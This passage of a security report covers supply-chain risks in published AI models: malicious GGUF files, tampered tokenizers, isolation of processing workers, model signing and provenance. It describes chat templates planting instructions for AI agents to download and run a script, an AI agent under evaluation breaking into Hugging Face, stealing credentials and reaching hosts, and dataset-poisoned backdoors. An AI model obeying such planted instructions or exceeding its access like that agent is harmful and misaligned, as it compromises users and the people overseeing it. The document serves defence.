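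If the original developer published a template, comparing the file's template with it is better still. Some programs, including llama.cpp, also let the user replace the file's template with a reviewed one.

### Five malicious files in 3.27 million repositories

As part of a project called Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, all advertised as "uncensored" or as having no safeguards left. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

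The account Mir2k had published two of them. Each contained a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models does not read. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The files' chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November the account replaced the templates, and the models began every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

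The other account, timdedid, had published three models whose templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script when a common phrase appeared in the user's message. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

Safetensors would have prevented only part of this. Its standard reader rejects data added after the weights, but the tampered template would have worked just as well beside a safetensors file. Ordinary antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

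Düzgün's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, though the article acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even a count of the people who downloaded the models would overstate the number of victims, because some people download a file and never use it. Loading a Mir2k model did not start the hidden program, and a timdedid model could do harm only through an agent that obeyed the instruction and had permission to run commands. The number of computers the attackers infected is unknown, as *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out.

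The five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaking its content policy. The download count had risen to 2,807 by then. Cornelißen checked the hub on 29 November and confirmed that all five were disabled, but found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Taking down a repository also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

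Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. Both rates are well below the one in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate false alarms. They are minimums, though, because the scan could detect only the tricks it checked for and did not cover repositories that Hugging Face had already taken down.

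### Tokenizer files

The tokenizer prepares the model's input and converts the output back into text. Someone who edits the tokenizer's tables can therefore change what the user reads as well as what the model receives. A test that examines only the weights would not detect the edit.

Aviatrix, summarising a May 2026 report in the trade publication Dark Reading, describes tampering that changes web addresses in a model's output so that they lead through the attacker's computer. If a program follows one of these addresses, the attacker can see the request and any password or key in it. The attack can affect models in any of the common weight formats that people run on their own machines, but not models that Hugging Face runs for them. Aviatrix sells network security and reports no actual victims, so its account is better evidence that the attack is possible than that it is common.

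A tokenizer file may list more than 100,000 word fragments, too many to read carefully. If the model is a variant of a known one, the reviewer can compare its tokenizer with the original developer's. Many variants need no changes to the tokenizer, in which case the files should have the same digest. Others add a few special tokens, which a comparison tool will show separately.

Converting a sentence to numbers and back is a weaker test than comparing the tokenizer with the original. If someone has swapped two entries in the tokenizer's table, the sentence can come back intact even though the model would read different words. A completely new model has no original to compare against, so the reviewer has to rely more on the publisher. Any Python code supplied for an unusual tokenizer needs the same review as the rest of the repository's code.

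### Whether to allow custom code

Custom code lets a laboratory publish a new kind of network as soon as it is ready. Without it, users must wait for a library's maintainers to write, test and release their own version. This delay is a problem for researchers, who may want to check a new model's results while other people are still deciding whether to rely on it.

A complete ban could also make people less safe. Someone determined to try the model might copy the publisher's code from another site and run it by hand, without any warning from the loader and probably without telling the security staff.

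Most people who download a model cannot judge whether several files of Python are safe, and even a skilled reader may miss code that an attacker has hidden carefully. With the consent option, each of these people must decide separately. Many will agree because they want the model to work, as with the unfamiliar callables in PyTorch's error messages.

Refusing to run the published code by default is the better rule, with exceptions for particular models. An organization can have one competent person read the code, then keep an internal copy of the reviewed version for everyone else. It can drop the exception when the library adds support for the design. Someone working alone who cannot read Python should usually wait for that support. The delay is a nuisance, but it mainly affects people who want new designs.

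### An order for the review

A review applies only to the files the reviewer saw. The hub saves each change to a repository as a commit, a version with its own long identifier, and a loader normally fetches the latest one. Pinning means telling the loader to use one particular commit. Without pinning, a person who checked the template in one of Mir2k's models on 24 November and downloaded the model two days later could have received a different template.

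Pinning also protected users of vulnerable Diffusers versions from CVE-2026-45804, because the check and the download then used the same files. It did not protect them from the other two flaws. Cornelißen notes that a matching digest proves only that a file has not changed, and anyone who pinned a Mir2k model on 24 November would have kept the hidden program.

A sensible order for the work is:

1. Choose a commit and pin its full identifier. A branch name such as "main" will not do, because the publisher can change what it refers to. Download the files once, record their digests, and review that copy.
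2. List every file. Look for pickles, compiled code and Python files that the model should not need, and find out why if the weights are missing.
3. Read the configuration files and note any code they select. If the code comes from another repository, pin that repository too. Transformers has a separate setting for the code's version.
4. Check whether a current version of the library already supports the design. If it does not, read all the custom code or reject the model.
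5. Read the chat template, including the one inside a GGUF file, and compare it and the tokenizer files with the original developer's.
6. Update the loading software before opening anything. For the flaws described here, that means Transformers 5.3.0 or later and a version of Diffusers after 0.39.0. Leave remote code off unless the review has approved it, and load the model for the first time on an isolated machine.
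7. When the publisher releases a new version, compare it with the pinned one and review whatever has changed before moving to it. Until then, keep using the old commit, unless the change repairs a security problem.

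## Isolating the machines that open other people's models

Many machines have to open whatever strangers upload, whereas a person reviewing a repository by hand can decide not to open it. A converter turns pickle files into safetensors, a previewer shows the first rows of a dataset on a web page, and a scanner looks for malicious content. An evaluation worker scores submitted models on test questions. A serving engine keeps a model in memory to answer users' requests.

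These machines attract attackers because they open files automatically, without anyone checking them first. An attacker whose upload fails can try another a minute later. Many of the machines also hold credentials. A converter needs permission to publish the new file, and a previewer may need to read private datasets. The machines are also often inside a company's network, where other machines trust them.

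Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls as for a build server, which runs programmers' code automatically. The comparison is right because a worker that opens untrusted pickles lets strangers run programs on a server that stores the company's passwords, which few companies would knowingly allow.

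### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets. One was a loader that could run code supplied with a dataset, much like the remote-code option for models. The other was a template injection, in which the software treated text in the dataset's configuration as a template and ran the instructions inside it.

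The intruder, an AI agent, went from the processing worker to the machine running it, collected credentials for the company's cloud services, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together) over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the source as its own models, which it had been evaluating.

Hugging Face's fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it describes the first weakness differently. A dataset in HDF5, a scientific format that older Keras models also use, made the loader return files from the worker's disk, which gave the agent the worker's source code and the secrets and tokens in its settings. The template injection then let the agent run code. The later description is probably more accurate,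 because by then Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July.

HDF5 files, like ONNX models, can refer to data stored in other files. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that the loader's allowlist covered only web addresses, not files on the worker.

After that, the agent relied mostly on stolen credentials. Cloud companies run a metadata service that gives a machine its own credentials on request. Hugging Face's workers could reach this service, and the company blocked their access only after the breach. One stolen credential worked on several clusters and had full administrative rights because of a configuration mistake. Most of the agent's actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). But an attacker that can try thousands of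 routes in a few days needs only a few to work, so a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years becomes much more dangerous.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had altered public models or datasets. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain computer-security challenges and their solutions. The agent gained write access to the company's source code, but noze reports that the company found no unauthorised changes and that its published packages matched their expected digests.

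Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if no altered package was published, the intruder may have been able to alter one. The findings also come from the company that was attacked, and anyone who downloaded a model that month has to rely on them unless the publisher signed the files.

Hugging Face closed both entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. Several monitoring systems had detected parts of the attack, but the company had not connected the warnings in time.

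### The conversion service in 2024

Two years earlier, HiddenLayer found that Hugging Face's online safetensors converter also opened strangers' files with a valuable credential close by.

A warning in the current conversion script advises people who distrust a file to use the hosted converter instead. This is good advice for protecting their own computers, but in 2024 the hosted converter itself ran the script, with the unrestricted loading that Trail of Bits had criticised in its 2023 audit.

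HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how an attacker could have stolen the token for SFconvertbot, the official account that sends owners the converted files, and used it to propose changes to any repository on the hub in Hugging Face's name. The converter ran in a container, a sealed-off part of a machine, so Hugging Face's other systems were fairly safe. But the container also held the token and could connect to the internet, which made the theft possible.

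HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and found that changes made by one file were still there for the next user. An attacker could therefore have altered every model that passed through the converter, or stolen the tokens of people converting private models. The service checked that the converted file was about the same size as the original, but the check ran in the same program as the hostile file, so the file could disable it.

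An owner would have struggled to spot the difference, because altered weights look like any other list of numbers. SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then. One Google image model, downloaded 3.8 million times in a month, had accepted only one pull request, from the bot. HiddenLayer did not take the token and saw no sign that anyone had tampered with this model, but it could not rule out an earlier attack on the service.

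According to Hugging Face's published code, the converter used PyTorch's restricted loader by early 2026. This stops ordinary malicious pickles, but the service cannot convert checkpoints the loader rejects, such as flair's, even though their users have the most to gain from a safe copy. The program that opens the pickle still holds the token for creating the pull request, so another serious flaw in the restricted loader, which has already had two, could expose the token again.

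### Copied code in serving engines

An attacker may be able to take over a serving engine without supplying a model. Large models often run on several processors or machines that send each other messages. Many engines do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it.

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a network connection that required no password, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the machine. Oligo then found almost identical code in other engines, whose developers had copied it from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's engine borrowed from both.

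The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November 2025. The projects had responded as follows by then:

| Engine | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with a format based on JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer design without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added a check, based on a secret key, that messages are genuine | May 2025 |
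| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | Had not fixed it | |

Meta's and Modular's fixes should last longest, because their messages can no longer make the receiver call a function. Nvidia's fix depends on a key that an intruder might copy from any one machine in the group, much as attackers did with SharePoint. The vLLM fix doesn't protect anyone who goes back to the old design.

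Copying also made the flaw harder to remove. No single library update could fix every engine, so someone had to find and repair each project's copy.

The danger of the flaw depends mainly on who can reach the connection. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working AI services. Not all of these are necessarily vulnerable, since many other programs use ZeroMQ safely. An engine's internal messages don't need to cross the public internet, so an operator can keep them on a private network, which blocks outsiders even before a fix is available.

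### Containing a single job

Suppose a company wants to convert a stranger's pickle to safetensors. It can divide the work so that the program opening the pickle has nothing worth stealing:

1. One program downloads the file, using a token if necessary, but does not open it.
2. A new worker starts with no credentials and no network connection. It can read the pickle but cannot change it.
3. The worker opens the pickle with a restricted loader and writes a safetensors file to an empty folder. It has a fixed limit on time, memory and disk space, so a file designed to exhaust them only ends its own job.
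4. The company keeps the new file and destroys the worker.
5. A program on another machine checks the new file with a strict safetensors reader.
6. Another program, which has the publishing token but never sees the pickle, uploads the result.

Each precaution blocks a different kind of harm and leaves something else possible.

| Precaution | What it prevents | What hostile code may still do |
|---|---|---|
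| Disposable worker | Staying on the machine to attack the next job | Spoil the current job |
| No standing credentials | Logging in elsewhere as the company | Attack systems that need no password |
| No outbound network | Sending out data or fetching instructions | Hide data in the output |
| Read-only inputs | Changing the original file or the worker's software | Read anything else on the worker |
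| Output checked as plain data | Passing a dangerous file to the next program | Change the weights in a valid file |

Starting a new worker for each file would have stopped the persistence that HiddenLayer demonstrated. Restarting the program is not enough if the disk stays the same.

Credentials are easy to overlook. A worker with no credentials in its files may still be able to get one from the cloud's metadata service, so the company has to block access to that service as well. If a job needs a credential, the credential should work for only one repository and expire within minutes.

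The network block should cover all connections, including those to the company's other machines. Blocking only a list of suspicious websites would have done little in July, because the agent communicated through ordinary, reputable public services. Some loaders download a tokenizer or another component as they run, but the first program can fetch these in advance and put them beside the model.

Making the input read-only does not keep anything secret. The dataset loader in July leaked information by reading files without changing them. The worker should therefore contain only the software and file needed for the current job.

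Attackers can also use the worker's output to get around a network block. During the breach, the agent received the results of its commands through Hugging Face's interface and through datasets on the hub. A scanner can prevent most of this by returning one of a few fixed answers, such as "safe", "unsafe" or "failed". A previewer has to return more, but the web page can display its output only as text and numbers, with a limit on length. No later program should unpickle anything the worker produced.

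A converted model is harder to check, because a valid safetensors file can hold any weights. For an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint, the checking program can compare the new file with the raw numbers in the original archive, which it can read without running the pickle. This would reveal most changes made during conversion, but it could miss a swap of names between two tensors of the same size, since the names are in the pickle.

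These precautions would not have blocked either route into Hugging Face's dataset workers. But without credentials, a metadata service or a network connection, the agent would probably have got no further than one worker. The precautions add complexity and make each worker slower to start, though the delay is small compared with the time needed to download a large model.

### Containers and virtual machines

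A company can run the disposable worker in a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container have their own view of the files and network, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. If the kernel has an exploitable bug, hostile code can escape the container and reach everything else on the host.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over this kernel is still inside the simulation. To get out, it has to find a flaw in the software that runs the simulation, and that software usually offers much less to attack. Researchers have broken out of virtual machines too, but virtual machines are the safer choice for files from strangers.

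The July breach is weaker evidence for virtual machines than it may seem. Hugging Face's workers ran in containers and the agent took control of the host, but noze reports that it did so by creating a new container with access to the host's disk. The cluster allowed this, so the agent did not need a kernel bug. A virtual machine with the same credentials and access to the metadata service could have given the agent a similar start.

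A company that has containers but no virtual machines should begin by removing credentials and network access from the containers. It should also run them without administrative rights and without access to the host's files.

Virtual machines traditionally took longer to start and used more memory than containers, though lightweight versions now start in under a second. They suit converters and scanners well because neither needs a graphics processor. Serving engines usually need one. Containers can share a graphics processor fairly easily, but only through the host's graphics driver, which is large, complicated software that hostile code could attack. Giving a virtual machine its own graphics processor avoids exposing the host's driver but costs more.

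A reply in the forum thread *How to ensure safe usage?* suggests giving each user of a shared server a separate virtual machine. A malicious download then can't easily reach other users' work. It can still reach everything in the virtual machine where it is opened, so users should not keep private files in the same virtual machine as untested models.

### Once the model is in use

A serving engine cannot be as isolated as a converter, because it has to receive questions and return answers. If it loads a hostile pickle, the pickle's code can read users' conversations and change the replies without opening any new connection. The code could also put part of one user's conversation into another user's answer. The engine should load only the safetensors copy and leave the pickle to the disposable worker.

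Isolation does not change what the weights do. A model that writes insecure programs will still write them inside a virtual machine, and the damage occurs later, when someone runs them on an ordinary computer.

Agents are even harder to contain, because they need access to other systems to be useful. A company can give an agent an account that only reads files, or require a person to approve each outgoing message, but each limit prevents the agent from doing some of the work the company wanted it to do. If an agent can read the company's mail and send replies without approval, a hostile chat template can make it leak that mail, however well the company has isolated the machine it runs on.

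## Verifying who published a model and how it was made

After the breach of July 2026, people who had downloaded unsigned models from Hugging Face had only the company's assurance that nobody had altered them. Publishers can sign their models so that users can detect changes without relying on the hub.

A signature shows which identity vouched for a set of files. A provenance record describes how someone made the files, for instance which earlier model and training data they used.

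### Digests

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, usually displayed as 64 letters and digits. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given one.

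Digests can identify harmful files as well as genuine ones. Cornelißen checked whether Ollama was still offering one of the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 by requesting the site's listing for the model. The listing contained the file's SHA-256 digest, which matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis, so Cornelißen didn't need to download it.

A digest on the model's own page gives weaker protection against tampering, because someone who can replace the file can usually replace the digest with one that matches. To detect this, the user has to get the digest from another source, or the publisher has to sign it.

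### Signing a folder of files

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that publishers sign one list that covers a model's whole folder. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights with a genuine but outdated chat template, and every signature would still be valid.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a format for such lists called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works with models of any size and file format (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

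Suppose a publisher has split a model's weights over two files. The folder might contain these six files, shown here with the first eight characters of invented digests:

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 5d0c71ae |
| config.json | e2947b10 |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 91fa3c6d |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 08b6d5f2 |
| model.safetensors.index.json | c47e192b |
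| tokenizer.json | 3a85e0c9 |

The publisher and the user then go through these steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes the digest of every file. It can work on several files, or several parts of a very large file, at once.
2. It puts the names and digests into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the public key cannot create signatures.
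4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, often called model.sig. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user downloads everything and tells a verification program whose signature to expect.
6. That program checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected identity.
7. It computes the digests of the files on the user's disk and compares them with the manifest. It accepts the model only if everything matches.

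Changes to the example would have these results:

| What happens to the folder | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| One byte changes in the second weight file | Fails, because that file's digest no longer matches |
| Someone adds a Python file | Fails, because the manifest does not list it |
| Someone deletes the tokenizer file | Fails, because a listed file is missing |
| Someone changes a file and corrects its digest in the manifest | Fails, because the signature no longer fits the manifest |
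| A stranger changes a file and signs the whole folder correctly | Fails only because the signer is not the expected one |
| The hub supplies last year's version with its original signature | Passes |

A stranger's signature on a model is as valid as the publisher's. Only the name is wrong, so the user has to know the publisher's name beforehand. This is why the main program for OMS has no default for verification, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), although it can sign a model without any settings. Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software.

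The user should get the signer's name from a source other than the model's repository, because an impostor's description page would list the impostor's name. IBM signs its Granite models and publishes the signer's email address in its own documentation.

The last row of the table matters when a publisher has fixed a flaw, because the old version's signature stays valid. A dishonest or careless hub could keep supplying a model with a flawed chat template, for example, so users need another way to find out which version is current. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true if users check the signature, but a hub can still withhold an update.

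A user can also weaken the check by excluding files from it. IBM's instructions exclude the folder where the version-control software Git keeps its records, which is reasonable because the loader doesn't need to read it. Someone who uses only the safetensors copy of a model can likewise exclude the pickle copy, but the loader must then open only the files that the verification program checked.

Signing and verifying a model adds little delay. In tests of an early version of the tool, Sigstore signed a 14-gigabyte model in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8. An ordinary laptop would probably take longer, since it has to read the whole model from disk.

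CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with the weights between training and publication. It advises users to verify a model just before loading it. Google (2025) also recommends verifying a model whenever someone uploads it to a hub or selects it for use. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that automates signature checks in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of machines.

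### Keys, accounts and a public log

OMS gives publishers several ways to prove their identity. The main ones differ in what the user has to know and what an attacker would have to steal.

| Method | What the user has to know | How an attacker could sign as the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's own key | The matching public key | Steal the private key |
| A company certificate | Which authority issues the company's certificates | Steal the private key or deceive the authority |
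| Sigstore | The account name and which company runs the login | Take over the account |

To sign a model with Sigstore, the publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to the publisher's account and expires within minutes. The signing program signs the model and then discards the key, so an intruder who breaks in later can't steal it the way attackers stole SharePoint's keys in 2025.

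In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders altered the company's software during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the altered version with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what leaked signing keys can do, but the intruders did not need a leaked key, so a short-lived certificate would not have helped.

Sigstore also records every signature in a public log. The log's operator cannot remove or change an entry without leaving evidence.

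This works by combining digests in pairs. If the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator computes one digest from A and B and another from C and D, then combines these two into a single digest for the whole log. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the digest of D and the combined digest of A and B. A verification program uses C and the digest of D to recompute their combined digest, combines that with the digest of A and B, and checks that the result matches the published digest for the whole log. For a log with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 digests. If the operator altered an old entry, the digest for the whole log would no longer agree with the digests that other people had saved.

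Publishers benefit most, because they can search the log for signatures under their own names. An unexpected entry would show that somebody had taken over an account. But publishers have to check the log themselves, and in October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a program to do this automatically.

A public log also reduces the signer's privacy by permanently recording their email address. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but outsiders may then be unable to inspect the log.

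### Which publishers sign their models

Nvidia has gone furthest in signing its models. According to CoSAI, since March 2025 it has signed every model of its own that it adds to NGC, its catalogue of AI software. It signs each version separately, with one signature covering the weights, configuration and tokenizer.

HiddenLayer says Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, is "actively adopting" OMS, though its models may not be signed yet. Meta, Microsoft and Intel helped with the specification, but that doesn't show that they sign their own models. Hugging Face has for years let publishers sign individual changes to a repository, without requiring it.

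Few people sign what they publish when signing is optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) collects earlier measurements from sites where programmers share code, though they measure slightly different things. In 2016, about 4% of projects on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, listed a signature. In 2023, a study found that 0.5% of PyPI packages, and 0.1% of those on its JavaScript counterpart npm, had signed releases in their GitHub repositories. Another study that year found a similarly low rate on Hugging Face.

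Many PyPI signatures were also useless. Woodruff reported in 2023 that some could not be verified because the public keys were missing.

The 2024 study measured signing on PyPI, Hugging Face, Docker Hub and Maven Central, the main site for Java packages. It concluded that a site's rules influence signing much more than news of attacks does. Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly all its packages have them.

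A hub could probably achieve the same by requiring signatures on new uploads. If Nvidia, which already signs its own models, completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will be able to set that rule for the largest hub. However, an impostor could easily comply with a rule that accepts any signature.

### Names that change hands

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, made up of the publisher's account and the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old two-part name.

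Deleting an account causes errors until someone else registers its name, so users may notice. They are less likely to notice after a merger. If one company buys another and moves the acquired company's models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, and existing software keeps working. If the company later deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name. The redirect then stops, and the same software loads the stranger's models without interruption.

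The researchers tested this on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. Vertex AI still listed some models whose publishers had left Hugging Face, and marked them as verified for use. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that connected to their own computer, and had Vertex AI run it. This gave them access to the container that held the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and could give an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud systems. The researchers removed the code from both models afterwards.

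They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Some of the references were in default settings or example programs, which developers may never review.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches every day for models whose publishers have disappeared, and prevents customers from running them. This protects Vertex AI customers, but when the researchers published their findings in September, anyone who fetched models by name alone was still vulnerable. Pinning a commit also protects users, because a new owner cannot recreate the old commit.

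A signature check would stop the attack if the user's software expected the original publisher's signature. But it would also reject a model after a genuine sale, because the new owner signs under a different name. Someone would then have to confirm the sale before changing the expected publisher, and a person in a hurry might skip the confirmation.

### Lookalikes and the false Qwen2 models

Most impostors can invent a name similar to a real organization's instead of reusing an abandoned one. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* describes accounts whose names resembled those of well-known organizations. Hugging Face has a process for verifying organizations, but a program that downloads a model by name does not check the verification mark on the web page.

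The password-stealing repository of May 2026 was a lookalike of this kind. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied the description page almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It was among the most popular repositories on the hub when HiddenLayer found it. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of who published a model, especially as automated downloads can raise download counts.

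A larger campaign became public in October 2026. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attacker was looking for people with powerful graphics processors who would load the model with remote code allowed.

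The most popular of these repositories, qwen2-tiny from an account called MENXIANGYU, contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine, disguised the miner as part of Linux and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the threat.

The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security cautions that not every download means an infected server. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which also suggests that there were fewer infections than downloads. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same group began earning cryptocurrency together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

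Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By the time Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

Software that accepted Qwen2 only with a signature from Alibaba would have rejected all of these. But the victims had accepted an unknown account as a source for a famous model and allowed its code to run, so most of them would probably have accepted its signature too.

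### Records of how a model was made

SolarWinds signed software that intruders had altered during the build. A provenance record addresses that risk by documenting the build. As CoSAI describes it, the record lists the process and inputs that produced a particular model, and the person or organization that vouches for this information. The user decides whether to trust that signer, then checks the signature on the record.

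SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for these records. A SLSA build record contains the digests of the finished file and its inputs, the build settings, and the name of the service that built the file. The levels indicate how hard the record is to forge.

| Build level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record exists | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
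| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code | Forgery by someone who controls the build's code |

A high level makes the record more reliable, but it does not mean that the inputs were good.

Sigstore has a separate project for producing SLSA records for models made with GitHub's automated build service or Google's cloud. This suits small models, but a laboratory usually trains a large model for weeks on machines it controls, so it also controls the service that signs the record. Level 3 could still prevent one employee from forging the record, but outsiders would have to trust the laboratory as a whole.

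An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, software and licences, while the SLSA record describes how the model was made. Two common formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

Engineers still have to decide how to connect these documents. In a public discussion of the OMS tools, the developer ralphbean asked whether a model's signature should cover the digests of its other documents. If it does, nobody can remove or replace a document unnoticed, but adding a new test result means signing the model again. An alternative is to include the model's overall digest in each document and sign each one separately. Users could then add new documents freely, but might not notice if one had disappeared.

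### From a base model to a GGUF file

Many people run a model that several others have modified or converted since the original laboratory published it. Suppose a laboratory releases a base model, a company fine-tunes it (trains it further) on medical questions, and a volunteer converts the result to GGUF so it can run on a laptop.

| Step | What changes | Record that connects it to the previous step |
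|---|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes the base model | | None needed |
| The company fine-tunes it | Some or all of the weights | The company's signed statement, with the base model's digest, the training data and the settings |
| The volunteer converts it | The format, often the precision of the numbers, and perhaps the chat template | The volunteer's signed statement, with the fine-tuned model's digest, the conversion program's version and the settings |

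The company can use the laboratory's signature to check the files it starts from. The company's new weights have different digests, so that signature does not cover them. For the same reason, the company's own signature does not cover the volunteer's GGUF file. CoSAI therefore recommends that everyone who alters a model sign the result and pass on what they verified about the original.

In practice, the record is often incomplete at the company's step. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the base model on the description page, but they type in the name themselves, and it may not identify a particular version. If it doesn't, and the laboratory has since changed its repository, nobody can tell which weights the company used.

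The record may have another gap at the volunteer's step, because volunteers often work under a pseudonym and sign nothing. Even a conscientious volunteer can only record the digest of the model they received, so if the company did not sign that model, the record goes back no further than the digest.

The most downloaded malicious GGUF model of November 2026 was Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, with 1,488 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup. Judging by the name, Alibaba made the base model, someone else removed its safeguards, and the account Mir2k published a converted copy. Even if the first two had signed their work, their signatures would not have applied to Mir2k's file. Mir2k could also have signed both its original upload and the later version with the hostile template, and both signatures would have been valid.

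Düzgün's free tool can rebuild a GGUF file to remove hidden data without changing the weights. However, the rebuilt file has a new digest, so any earlier signature no longer matches.

The conversion step is at least fairly easy to check. If the volunteer has recorded the conversion program's version and settings, another person can convert the same model and compare the two files. The tensors should usually be identical, but comparing them alone would have missed the Windows program at the end of Mir2k's models and any change to the chat template, so the comparison has to cover the whole file. A hub could do this automatically for popular conversions. The original publisher could also release its own signed GGUF file, so users would not need the volunteer.

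### Why retraining cannot confirm the record

Programmers can confirm how someone built an ordinary program by building it again, but this rarely works for trained weights. If several people compile the same source code and each get a file with the same digest as the published program, that program almost certainly came from that code.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among thousands of units and may combine their results in a different order each time. Training uses the rounded result to adjust the weights, then repeats this many thousands of times. The weights from two runs therefore grow increasingly different, even if the finished models perform equally well.

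The runs may also differ in their random starting values, the order of the training examples, the number of processors or where a crash forced a restart. PyTorch has settings that remove much of this variation but usually slow training. Even with these settings, its developers do not promise identical results on different hardware or with different PyTorch versions.

Repeating the training to check the record would require the training data, which few publishers release, and might cost as much as the original training. For a large model, the training record therefore remains an unverified claim by whoever signed it.

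### How a backdoor can pass every check

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose an attacker adds documents to a public dataset so that models trained on it write insecure programs when a prompt contains that phrase. A laboratory downloads the dataset, records its digest correctly, trains a model and signs everything. The model has a backdoor even though its files are genuine and the record of how it was made is accurate.

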